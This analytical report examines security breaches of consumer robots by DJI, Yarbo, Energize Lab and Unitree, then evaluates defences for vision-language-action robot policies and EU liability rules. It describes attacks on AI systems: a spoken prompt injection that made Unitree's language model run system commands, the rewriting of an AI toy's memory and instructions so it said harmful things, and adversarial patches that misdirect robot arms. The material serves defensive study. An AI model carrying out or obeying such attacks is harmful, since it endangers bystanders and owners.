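Researchers ran the experiments with patches and perturbations on their own robots or in simulators. Strangers could get into customers' robots through much simpler weaknesses, such as a password shared by every robot of one make. In three of the four main cases from 2025 and 2026, the people who found the flaws could look through the cameras and move the robots. None of the published accounts, the latest from October 2026, describes anyone using a calculated perturbation or patch.

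### DJI's robot vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to use a game controller to steer his new Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he was its owner. According to Popular Science, the servers also accepted this token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries.

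Azdoufal could watch live video from these vacuums, listen through their microphones and see floor plans of the homes. The vacuums' internet addresses showed roughly where they were. He told The Verge, in *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, that he could also drive them, and he said he had tried out the access with a friend. DJI keeps the data on servers in the United States, but a server's location offers little protection against someone whose credentials it accepts. TechSpot points out that Azdoufal reached the data from Spain.

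It is unclear who found the flaw first. Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, which contacted DJI. DJI told Popular Science that its own review had already found the problem in late January 2026, and that it released automatic updates on 8 and 10 February. By DJI's dates, the repair took about two weeks.

Those updates didn't fix everything. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that it was still possible to view video without the security PIN, and TechSpot mentions another weakness that The Verge considered too severe to describe. DJI said it was still working on fixes. It reportedly paid Azdoufal a $30,000 reward.

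### Yarbo's garden robots

Yarbo sells a 200-pound (90-kilogram) tracked robot that can mow grass or clear snow, depending on the attachment. On 7 May 2026, the security researcher Andreas Makris published a report on flaws that let him take over these robots remotely from Germany. Hollister watched him do it and described it in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (2026).

All the robots had the same administrator password. If an owner changed it, the next software update changed it back. Each robot also had a remote-access channel for Yarbo's support staff, which the owner couldn't switch off. Yarbo's phone apps also contained login details for its messaging servers, which were the same for all users and devices, according to *CVE-2026-10557*, an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws.

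Makris took control of a robot that was mowing a field in upstate New York and steered it while Hollister watched through its camera. He could also retrieve owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations. Hollister used this information to find one owner's house, and the owner confirmed that the passwords were his.

Hollister then lay down in the path of another owner's robot to see whether it would stop for him. It climbed onto him and pinned him down until Makris backed it off. The blades weren't spinning. The robot was driving in reverse, so the test doesn't show how it would have reacted to a person in front of it. Makris says an attacker can also remotely release the robot's emergency stop after someone has pressed it.

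The number of affected robots is uncertain. Fox News, citing Makris's report, puts it at roughly 6,000. Hollister writes that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide, about 5,400 of them on a map of the United States and Europe.

Yarbo at first told Makris that his robot "remains completely secure and under your exclusive control". Security researchers generally wait for a repair before publishing, but Makris then published his findings without waiting because he thought only public pressure would make the company act. After the report appeared, Yarbo (2026) accepted that Makris's core technical findings were accurate and that its first response had been inadequate.

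Yarbo still qualifies some of Makris's findings. He objected that the robot restores the remote-access software if the owner deletes it. Yarbo says it designed this mechanism to protect important files from accidental deletion, but concedes that the effect can undermine trust. It also says that some findings concern old servers, test set-ups or versions made for particular dealers, and don't apply to the robots it currently ships.

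Within days of the report, Yarbo temporarily closed the remote-access channels and reset the administrator passwords. By 18 May, Yarbo said it had permanently retired the shared password. In a later update, it said that by 10 June it had also given each robot its own login details and limited users to robots they owned or had permission to use. By the company's account, the main repairs took about five weeks.

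The last of these repairs was essential. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026) explains that Yarbo's servers hadn't checked whether a user was allowed to command a particular robot. Anyone with a valid login could command any robot by giving its serial number, and the robots' status messages revealed those numbers. If Yarbo had only removed the shared login details, anyone who stole one customer's login could still have commanded the whole fleet.

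A second researcher, Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec, reported the shared login details to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. OffSeq's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure*, a summary of CISA's advisory, mentions no known criminal use of the flaws.

### Energize Lab's toy robots

Eilik and Eiliko are small talking robots from the Chinese company Energize Lab. Azdoufal bought one a few months after the DJI case and found that he could read other owners' conversations with their robots. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports a total of 13 million conversations from about 68,000 active robots. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*, which summarises Azdoufal's own report, gives a figure of 8.3 million.

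The company's software had analysed these conversations to build profiles of the owners and their families, including more than 31,000 of children. Photographs of children and short sound recordings, including one of a baby crying, were also available at public web addresses. Energize Lab had promised in its privacy policy to delete such recordings once it had processed them, according to Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*.

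The breach involved stored photographs, and the reports describe no access to live video. Only a larger model in the same family has a camera. The robots send their owners' speech to servers in Beijing, where a large language model writes the replies. Some of these servers required no login, so Azdoufal could change what a robot said by rewriting its memory and instructions or switching it to a different language model.

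He tried this on a robot that Hollister had bought in August. It told Hollister that his parents had died in a car accident, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car.

Others had apparently broken in before Azdoufal. Cybernews reports that in March 2026 attackers installed malicious software on a server that Energize Lab shared with two organisations in Pakistan. Azdoufal believed the attackers were close to being able to replace the robots' software, though there was no evidence that they had done so. This is the only one of the four cases with signs of a malicious break-in.

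Energize Lab didn't respond to Azdoufal's warnings, and The Verge wrote to ten company email addresses without getting a substantive answer. TGRT Haber's *Sevimli yüzün arkasında büyük tehlike* reports that the company apologised and closed the outside access after the story appeared in October. The company also disabled the interface for changing replies and suspended the robots' long-term memory. Hollister's first test was in August, so strangers could reach the conversations for at least six weeks.

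### Unitree's humanoids

Researchers from Darknavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, showed in December 2025 that they could take over a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration for a reporter in which the robot stopped responding to its own controller after about a minute. On the attacker's command, it rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

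Later that month, the team presented two attacks at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. The first used the radio link between Unitree's G1 humanoid and its handheld remote control. According to heise online's *39C3*, the link was unencrypted and protected mainly by a two-byte code. A computer can try all 65,536 possible values of such a code. An attacker within radio range could then drive the robot without ever touching it.

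The second method started with a spoken or typed sentence that tricked the robot's built-in language model into running system commands. Qu, Xu and Xiao explain in *Skynet Starter Kit* that combining this with a flaw in Unitree's online management service gave the team complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including live video from its camera.

Unitree said it could fix the radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware, so existing robots would keep it. The company had set up a security department in the second half of 2025, but Qiao found that some competitors still had none. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that some makers ship robots with remote login and low-level motor control switched on because this helps developers. Carmakers usually switch such functions off before selling a car.

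Other researchers had found weaknesses in Unitree's robots before. In April 2025, Makris and a colleague reported an undisclosed remote-access service in its robot dogs. Makris told Axios (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025) that they couldn't say whether it was deliberate or just "sloppy programming". In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two more flaws that gave attackers full control of the G1's research version, one of them over Bluetooth. It was not clear which software versions, if any, fixed them.

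The G1 is only partly a home robot, because universities, companies and event organisers buy many humanoids. The number of G1s sold is disputed. The Darknavy team said Unitree had sold more than 50,000, which is hard to reconcile with the industry estimate of about 20,000 humanoids of all makes deployed worldwide in 2025.

### Why these intruders needed no patch

The table compares what the finders could do in each case. The third column is the one that matters for attacks on learned policies.

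| Robot | See camera images | Alter images before the robot uses them | Command the robot | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | Live video | Not reported | Drive it | About two weeks for the main flaw, others open longer |
| Yarbo | Live video | Not reported | Drive it, and reportedly release its emergency stop | About five weeks after publication |
| Energize Lab | Stored photographs | Not reported | Change what it says | At least six weeks |
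| Unitree G1 | Live video | Not reported | Full control of its movements | Radio flaw not repairable on existing robots |

An intruder with full control of a Yarbo or Unitree robot's computer could probably also have altered the camera images, but had no need to because they could drive the robot directly.

These robots also had few learned camera policies for a patch to fool. Most robot vacuums navigate by explicit rules, Energize Lab's toys mainly talk, and people normally control the G1 with an app or a handheld remote. The absence of patch attacks from these cases is therefore weak evidence of how common such attacks might become once many home robots use learned camera policies.

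A patch attack might also go unnoticed, because a printed pattern on a kitchen table leaves no records and the owner may only see a robot that keeps dropping things. By contrast, a break-in through a server can leave records there, and the people who found these four flaws announced what they had done.

The four cases are better evidence about whole-image attacks. Makris and the Darknavy team took full control of the software on robots that anyone could buy, which suggests that an outsider could gain the access these attacks need.

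### One flaw for a whole fleet

A company's robots usually share servers and software, and sometimes passwords, so a single flaw can expose all of them. One token gave access to thousands of DJI vacuums, and every Yarbo robot shared one set of login details. CISA's advisory, *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), warns that an attacker could send commands to the whole fleet.

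The people who found the flaw could read data from thousands of robots, but the published accounts describe them sending commands to only a few. They inferred that they could control the rest because the servers accepted the same credentials for every robot. The inference is strong, but a large attack might still have run into limits that a test on a few robots wouldn't reveal.

An attack can also spread without a shared server. At GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, demonstrators showed hijacked robots passing the attack to others nearby, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. Disconnecting a robot from the internet would not prevent this if the attack travels over a local wireless link.

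Sharing also helps the maker with repairs. DJI fixed the main flaw in all its vacuums within days of the first update, and owners didn't have to do anything. Yarbo's updates reached every robot that was online, though worried owners who had disconnected their robots had to reconnect them to get the updates. But Unitree said it couldn't repair its radio flaw in existing hardware.

The other half of the scale argument is that a single calculated pattern could affect every robot with the same policy. This is a reasonable inference from laboratory results, but it wasn't tested in any of the four breaches. Patches have transferred between different models in simulation, and two copies of the same policy are more alike than two different models. But homes differ, so a printed pattern that works on one kitchen table may fail on another.

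A printed patch also affects only the robots that see it. To reach 10,000 homes, an attacker would have to get it into 10,000 rooms, perhaps by printing it on the packaging of a popular product. But if the robots sent their camera images to a shared server that ran the policy, an intruder on that server could add the same stored digital perturbation to every image.

Energize Lab's toys come closest to this scenario. Their language model runs on shared servers, and Azdoufal changed its replies by altering its memory and instructions. He said an attacker could do the same to the entire fleet at once. But he changed words, not camera images, and the robots responded with speech. An equivalent attack on robots that move would require a company that runs their control policy on a server, a flaw that lets the attacker change the images, and a perturbation that works in many homes. Each is plausible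 on its own, but none of the four breaches combined all three.

### People who didn't choose the robot

An owner can read about a flaw, install an update or stop using the robot. Matt Petach, the retired network engineer whose mower drove onto Hollister, had put it on a separate guest network because he treats such devices as potentially hostile. His visitors and neighbours couldn't have taken that precaution, and most wouldn't have known that a stranger could watch through the robot's camera.

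Children are the best-documented example. Many of the children in Energize Lab's profiles were presumably too young to understand what the company was recording, and the baby in the sound recording certainly was. Children who didn't own one of the robots could also be affected, because the profiles described family relationships.

Neighbours and passers-by face similar risks outdoors. A garden robot's camera can film the street or the house next door, and a hijacked mower can leave its owner's lawn. Makris found 12 Yarbo robots within three kilometres of a major power plant. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that he also worried about a Unitree robot dog that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing. People who meet a police robot in the street have no say in how well its operators secure it.

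Malfunctioning robots have already hurt bystanders. A humanoid collided with and injured an elderly spectator at a demonstration in Chengdu, China, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026). A researcher told Qiao about a four-legged robot that slammed into children at a Beijing robot conference in August 2025. Neither account describes an attack, but an attack that made a robot move the same way would be just as dangerous.

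None of the four breaches involved a robot caring for an ill or disabled person. Such a breach would be dangerous because someone who can't get out of bed can't move away from the robot or unplug it. They may also depend on the robot, so switching it off after every suspicious movement could put them at risk too.

In an emergency, a bystander can't use the owner's app and may have only the robot's stop button. If Makris is right that an attacker could release Yarbo's emergency stop remotely, even that button offered little protection. A stop that physically cuts power to the motors, and that only someone standing at the robot can reset, would protect a bystander whether a stolen password, a patch or an ordinary fault caused the dangerous movement.

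## A defence with a proof: what CertVLA guarantees and what it leaves open

An emergency stop helps only after a robot has started to move dangerously. A defence for the policy itself could act earlier, by preventing a patch from changing the robot's movement. The simple image filters that researchers tried on OpenVLA rarely did this, and none came with a certificate. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) present a defence for VLAs that can provide one. Several of them had also developed the transferable patches in *When Robots Obey the Patch*.

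### Hiding a patch without knowing where it is

To hide a patch whose location is unknown, CertVLA uses a fixed set of square masks, each of which replaces one part of the camera image with a neutral value before the policy receives the image. The masks overlap so that any patch up to a chosen size lies completely under at least one of them. The idea comes from PatchCleanser, a defence for image classifiers.

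If the patch is at most P pixels wide, each mask is M pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, the masks are sure to hide the patch when

P ≤ M − s + 1

Masks that are 75 pixels wide and start 38 pixels apart hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide. In the worst case, a 38-pixel-wide patch starts 37 pixels in from a mask's left edge, and their right edges line up. The same rule applies to height.

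Using fewer masks means each must be larger. In a picture 224 pixels wide, nine masks would each have to cover about a fifth of the picture to ensure that at least one hides a 38-pixel patch wherever it appears, while 64 masks could cover about 7% each. Larger masks also hide more of what the robot needs to see. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the masks without changing their number, fewer runs succeeded and fewer received a certificate.

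The robot still doesn't know which mask hides the patch. CertVLA gets around this by adding a second mask:

1. Cover the image with one mask and let the policy propose a movement.
2. Keep that mask in place, add every mask in the set in turn as a second one, and let the policy propose a movement each time.
3. If all of these proposals are close enough to the one from step 1, carry out the movement from step 1.
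4. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask.

At least one of the second masks must hide the patch. Step 2 therefore compares the movement with at least one proposal that the patch couldn't influence, even though nobody knows which.

### How close is close enough

Covering part of an image changes the proposed movement a little even without an attack, so CertVLA can't require identical movements. It measures the difference between two proposed movements as a share of the largest possible difference, as the normalised action discrepancy does, and averages that share over the control numbers and the steps the robot is about to carry out.

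Some pairs of masks change the movement more than others, for instance because they hide the gripper. Lu and colleagues therefore recorded these differences in runs without an attack and found the value Q that 95% of the differences stayed below for each pair. A pair's score is its current difference divided by Q. If Q is 0.04 and the difference is 0.05, the score is 1.25.

A second set of unattacked runs determines the tolerance, which is the highest score that still counts as agreement. The program gives each run a score

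S = max_q min_i max_j z_qij

where z_qij is the score at decision q with first mask i and second mask j. For each decision, the program takes the first mask whose worst disagreement is smallest, and the run's score is the highest of these values. S is thus the lowest tolerance at which every decision in the run would have passed.

The robot's developer chooses α, the share of unattacked runs that may fail the check. With n calibration runs, the tolerance is the k-th smallest score, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the tolerance is the 95th smallest score. If a new unattacked run is statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the run has at least a 95% chance of passing.

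In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues set α to 50% rather than 5%. With 99 runs, the tolerance would then be the 50th smallest score. The smaller tolerance makes the guarantee stricter because the movement has to stay closer to the comparison, but up to half of all unattacked runs may contain a decision without a certificate. A developer who chooses 5% will get fewer decisions without a certificate, but the larger tolerance gives an attacker more room to alter the movement.

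### What the proof covers

Lu and colleagues prove that if a decision passes the check, the robot's movement is within the tolerance of one that the policy would propose in the same situation with the patch hidden. This holds for every possible pattern on the patch, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and the patch moves between decisions. If every decision in a run passes, the guarantee covers every movement in the run.

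An attacker can still push each movement in the same direction, up to the tolerance. The proof compares each movement with the one the robot would have made from the same position without the patch. It doesn't guarantee that the robot's whole path stays close to the unpatched one. The main text gives no values for the tolerance, so it is hard to say how many centimetres off course an attacker could push the robot.

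The guarantee extends to task success only if every run whose movements all stay this close to the masked proposals ends in success. Lu and colleagues state this as a separate assumption, but nobody can check it in advance for every run a robot might make. They count a certified run in their results only if it also succeeded, so the results don't show how often certified runs failed.

The proof doesn't guarantee people's safety either. It compares the robot's movement with the one the policy would produce without the patch, and even the movement without the patch may be dangerous. A mask could also hide someone's hand, and the policy would then calculate the movement from an image that doesn't show the hand.

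The guarantee also requires the patch to fit into a single square of the permitted size in every camera view that the defence protects. Two patches far apart would break this rule, and a patch on the table might too, because it fills more of a wrist camera's picture as the robot's hand approaches. Some of the paper's additional tests used a limit of 38 pixels. A patch covering 5% of the image, as in several of the attacks on VLAs, is about 50 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, so it would need a higher limit. Raising the limit lowered both the success rate and the share of certified runs.

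CertVLA's guarantee does not cover perturbations of the whole image, because masking the whole image would leave the policy with no visual information. An intruder who controls the camera's connection can change every pixel, and strong light can also alter the whole picture.

### Up to 91 evaluations for one decision

With nine masks, CertVLA runs the policy at most 91 times: once on the uncovered image, nine times with one mask and 81 times with two. It stops as soon as one first mask passes all its checks, so the best case takes 11 runs: one on the uncovered image, one with the first mask and nine with a second mask added.

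The paper's main text gives no measured delay, but a rough estimate is possible. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *RECLAIM* that undefended OpenVLA needs about 0.265 seconds per decision on a high-end graphics card. At that speed, 91 evaluations in a row would take about 24 seconds, and 11 would take about 3 seconds. A faster policy or hardware that processes several images at once would shorten this. If all masks use the same colour, covering the same two areas in either order gives the same picture, so the program could also skip repeats and evaluate at most 46 pictures.

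However, nine masks may be optimistic. One of the paper's additional tests used an 8-by-8 grid of masks, which requires 66 evaluations in the best case and 4,161 in the worst.

A robot that stands still during the calculation works very slowly. If it keeps moving, it acts on an old picture, and the certificate applies only to the scene in that picture. *CertMask*, by Lyu, Lin and colleagues, describes a method for image classifiers that takes less computation because it needs one round of masks instead of two. However, it certifies labels and would have to be adapted to certify movements.

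### Success with and without a certificate

Lu and colleagues tested CertVLA on the four LIBERO task groups against patches and against calculated textures on objects. The table shows average success rates with the defence on. "Certified" means the robot completed the task and every decision in the run passed the check. π0.5 is the successor to π0.

| Policy | Patches: success | Patches: certified | Textures: success | Textures: certified |
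|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, with extra training | 94% | 82.5% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% | 94% | 78% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% | 84% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These results don't include success rates for the same policies without the defence or without an attack, so they don't show how much of the success is due to CertVLA. Its effect is especially hard to judge for OpenVLA, because Lu and colleagues had given that policy extra training on images with two masks. The averages also hide a low success rate for OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in only 40% of runs on long tasks with calculated textures.

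The certified rates are oddly high. With α at 50%, only about half of all unattacked runs should pass at every decision, yet OpenVLA-OFT passed at every decision in at least 94% of its runs under patch attack. This could be because the set of calibration runs was very small or because the test runs differed from the calibration runs. If the test runs differed, the promised rejection rate wouldn't apply to them. The proof about patches would still hold, because it is valid for any tolerance.

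The real-robot test used π0.5 on a Piper arm with two cameras and ran ten trials of a pick-and-place task per condition. The robot succeeded nine times without an attack and four times with a printed patch and no defence. With CertVLA it succeeded six times under attack, and three of those runs were fully certified. The difference between four and six successes could easily be chance, so the test doesn't establish that the defence helps on a real arm.

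If no mask passes, the robot acts anyway. CertVLA selects the first mask with the lowest score so far, carries out its movement and marks the run as uncertified. The program stops checking a mask as soon as one score exceeds the tolerance, so the selected mask might have scored even worse in the skipped checks.

A more cautious robot would stop whenever a certificate was missing. It would complete only the fully certified runs, three out of ten on the real arm and about 62% for π0 in the simulator. Whether stopping is safe depends on what the robot is doing, for instance whether it is holding up something heavy.

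The proof also doesn't establish how often the robot will find a certificate under attack. An attacker who can't move the robot far within the tolerance could instead look for a patch that makes the masked proposals disagree, so that the robot falls back on uncertified movements. Even a few uncertified movements might matter, since Wu and colleagues found that robots often failed to recover from a two-second attack after the patch was gone.

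### Repairing the image without a proof

RECLAIM, released in November 2026, is much faster than a defence that needs 91 evaluations per decision, and it needs no extra training. Every 20 control steps, it searches for up to five areas that persistently hold the model's attention, giving less weight to areas where the robot's own arm and gripper should appear. It then tries nine edits on each area, such as painting it grey, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. It gives priority to edits that draw attention away from the area and make the model more certain about its next movement. A different kind of edit has to leave the model's attention to the rest of the scene much the same, which helps rule out edits that remove something useful.

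Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM only in the simulator. Under the largest-deviation patch attack, OpenVLA failed all 240 runs without the defence and succeeded in 52.9% with it. Its success rate with neither an attack nor a defence was 68.75%. Under three other patch attacks, the defended robot succeeded in 38% to 55% of runs. RECLAIM raised the success rate of another VLA, NORA, only from 37.1% to 40.1% under attack.

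RECLAIM can also reduce task completion when there is no attack. With a plain grey square in view, OpenVLA completed 53.3% of long tasks without RECLAIM and 28.3% with it. A robot that regularly encounters unfamiliar but harmless objects might therefore do better on long tasks without this defence.

RECLAIM takes 0.55 seconds per step on average, about twice as long as OpenVLA alone. Most steps take about 0.26 seconds, but every twentieth takes nearly 6 seconds.

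*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) checks the camera against the sensors in the robot's joints. The defence calculates from the joint positions where the arm should appear in the image, and works out from the model's features where the model locates it. If the two places are too far apart, the defence treats this as an attack and suppresses the suspicious parts of the image. The paper that introduced the first printed patch for OpenVLA had suggested a similar check on joint positions but did not try it.

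A real robot arm putting a toy duck into a bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with a patch and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. This is much stronger evidence than CertVLA's ten trials, although it comes from one task and one kind of patch. The defence depends on an accurately calibrated camera and on joint sensors that the attacker can't falsify. The paper acknowledges that it can also miss a patch that makes the model misjudge an object while still perceiving the arm correctly.

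### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the policy itself, so it adds no delay when the robot is running. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a version for the image encoder. During training, a program repeatedly calculates new patches, adds them to recorded images, and adjusts the encoder until the features of the patched image resemble those the original encoder produced for the clean one. A second training goal keeps the features of clean images unchanged, so that the robot can still do its tasks. The program also restarts the patch from random colours at regular intervals, because an encoder trained against a single patch might learn to ignore only that one.

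In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested this method and their own defence on OpenVLA in the simulator. Their defence also trains the encoder on patched images, but it mainly teaches the policy to attend to the same parts of the scene as it would without the patch. The table shows failure rates under two attacks. The older attack is from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, and the newer one is Yin and Zhang's own, which draws the model's attention to the patch.

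| Training | No attack | Older attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Older defence | 26.5% | 66.8% | 96.6% |
| Yin and Zhang's defence | 23.3% | 25.7% | 25.9% |

The older defence gave some protection against the attack used in its training, though very unevenly. The robot still failed 99.8% of the tasks that test how it handles different objects. The defence was almost useless against the newer attack.

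Yin and Zhang ran 500 trials per condition across five tasks on a real Piper arm. The success rate was 71.6% without an attack and 23% with a printed patch. The older defence raised it to 40.6%, and their own raised it to 67.4%. This is by far the largest real-robot test of any of these defences, but the same team designed the new attack, the new defence and the test.

### Why the attacker has to know the defence

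An existing patch was designed against the undefended policy. If it stops working once a defence is added, the defence may have removed the weakness, or the attacker may only need to calculate a new patch. A fair test therefore lets the attacker account for the defence when searching for a patch. Someone attacking RECLAIM, for example, could look for a patch that misleads the robot without holding the model's attention for long.

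Some defences resist the usual gradient-based search for harmful patterns only because they make the gradient useless. For example, if the program either applies an edit or doesn't, the attacker has no smooth slope to follow. Harmful patterns may still exist, and an attacker could find them by trial and error or by replacing the defence with a smooth approximation during the search.

Zhu and colleagues report no test in which the attacker adapted to RECLAIM. Yin and Zhang's 25.9% is more convincing because they recalculated their patches with full access to the defended encoder. But their attack still followed the strategy that the defence had trained against. They acknowledge that future attackers might use a different one, such as imitating objects named in the instruction. The older defence failed against their new attack, which shows why such a change of strategy matters.

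Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of their joint-sensor check and added its warning signal to the attacker's search. Patches that avoided detection became less harmful, eventually doing about as little damage as random noise. This is good evidence that the check works against the attack they tried, on one model and one group of tasks, but a better search might still succeed. CertVLA's proof removes this doubt for patches within its size limit, but it requires many more evaluations, which Wang and colleagues criticise.

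### Authenticating the camera images

CertVLA doesn't cover changes to the whole image. The maker can guard against these by protecting the connection between the camera and the policy. The camera sensor and the robot's computer share a secret key. For each image, the sensor calculates a short code from the image, the key and a running number, and sends the code with the image. The computer repeats the calculation and rejects the image if the codes differ. Without the key, an intruder on the connection can't produce a valid code for an altered image. The running number prevents them from replaying old images. A digital signature serves the same purpose but uses separate keys for signing and checking.

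Encryption that only hides the images would not be enough, because some methods let an intruder change a message they can't read. The robot also needs a rule for handling rejected images. If it stops after several in a row, an intruder can still halt it but can no longer steer it with calculated images.

Authentication stops perturbations and digital patches that someone inserts between the sensor and the check, including those that cover the whole image. It doesn't stop a printed patch or a laser aimed at the lens, because the sensor would correctly sign what it recorded. It also doesn't help if an intruder controls the computer that runs the policy and can change the image after the check. Signed camera images would therefore complement CertVLA, because signing protects the connection and CertVLA limits the effect of a small printed patch.

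### Limits on speed, force and distance

A separate safety controller can limit the robot's movements regardless of why the policy proposed them. It uses its own sensors, and either sits between the policy and the motors or can cut the motors' power. A speed limit makes collisions less severe because a moving arm's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy. A force limit stops the arm when it pushes too hard against something, which could prevent it from crushing or trapping someone. A distance limit stops the robot before it reaches a person.

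The required distance depends on how fast everyone moves and how long the robot takes to stop. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards them at 0.5. The controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows evenly to a stop over another 0.3 seconds. The person covers 64 centimetres in that time and the arm about 13, so the controller has to start reacting while they are at least 77 centimetres apart. If the stop had to wait 24 seconds for the policy's next certified decision, the person could walk 38 metres. Even with CertVLA, a robot near people therefore needs a separate, much faster way to detect them.

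These limits protect people only if they work independently of whatever the attacker controls, as the laser scanner did in the corridor takeover experiment. An intruder with full control of the robot may be able to change limits that exist only in its ordinary software.

A robot under attack can stay within all limits of this kind and still fail every task. The limits also have to fit the task, since a contact force that is harmless with a rounded gripper can cause a deep cut with a knife, and a slow arm can still spill boiling water. A care robot that lifts someone out of bed can't keep its distance from them, so its maker would have to rely more on limits on speed and force, and on a way of stopping that doesn't drop the person.

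## Who is responsible under European law

None of the defences tested so far stops every attack, so a court may have to decide who pays for the harm a successful one causes. A hypothetical case shows how European Union law would divide the responsibility. In March 2027, a family buys a newly imported home robot with a learned camera policy. A visitor sticks a printed pattern on a kitchen cupboard. While the robot is carrying a pan of boiling water to the sink, the pattern comes into its camera's view, the arm swings the wrong way and the water scalds a child.

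Product safety law sets out what the maker had to do before selling the robot, and national authorities enforce it with fines, sales bans and recalls. Liability law determines who compensates the child. In a liability case, the court must presume that the robot was defective if the family shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.

### Machinery or household appliance?

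Several of the maker's duties depend on whether the robot legally counts as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its definition of machinery covers powered assemblies with at least one moving part and a specific application, and a robot arm easily fits it. But Article 2 excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules, and a robot with Wi-Fi falls under the radio rules. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance".

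Current practice is mixed on whether robots count as machinery. The Chinese maker Ecovacs classes a floor-cleaning robot with household electrical appliances in its *EU-Declaration of conformity* (2025). But EGMF's *Robotic Mowers*, a guide from the garden machinery industry, lists the older machinery directive among the laws that apply to mowers. The law firm SKW Schwarz writes that humanoid robots generally count as machinery. AiMOGA, a robotics unit of the carmaker Chery, says it obtained machinery certification for its humanoid Mornine, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

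None of this settles the status of a robot built only for housework. If it is an appliance, the radio equipment rules govern its basic physical safety. The General Product Safety Regulation, which the firm Osborne Clarke (2026) lists among the laws for consumer robots, covers the remaining risks. Under Article 6, whether a product counts as safe can also depend on cybersecurity features that protect it against outside influences, including malicious third parties. Appliance makers therefore have to consider attackers too, though this rule is much less detailed than the machinery rules.

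### The AI Act's rule on misleading inputs

The most explicit European rule on adversarial patches is Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. High-risk AI systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which include patterns meant to misdirect a robot. The article sets no minimum success rate under attack and doesn't require a certificate of the kind CertVLA produces.

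Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk if certain EU product laws cover the product, the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the relevant law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the first condition. A safety component is now a part meant to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure endangers people or property. AI used solely for convenience or automation doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy controlling a robot that carries boiling water probably meets this condition, even if the maker sells it as a convenience. An introductory recital gives more weight to the maker's intended purpose, but recitals can't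 override the articles.

The second condition is harder to meet. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A safety function protects people, for example by stopping the arm when someone comes close. Carrying a pan is not one. The network that recognises the child and stops the arm could therefore be high-risk while the policy that carries the water is not.

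It is also unclear whether a network is "self-evolving" if its parameters stay fixed after training. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) lists self-evolving behaviour among the new subjects the regulation addresses, but the regulation doesn't define the term. Official guidance hasn't settled the matter either, and according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the group drafting it had not fully approved its text on AI safety functions by October 2026.

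If the robot is an appliance, its policy is even less likely to be high-risk. The radio equipment rules let makers assess physical safety themselves. Under the Omnibus, an independent assessment required only for other risks, such as radio interference, doesn't count towards the second condition. The policy in the kitchen case is therefore probably not high-risk under either classification, although a court could read the new wording differently.

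### Later dates and a different route for machinery

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, a year later than planned, and on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as emotion recognition. A home robot that tries to recognise the family's emotions could fall under the earlier date because of that function, whether or not its arm counts as high-risk.

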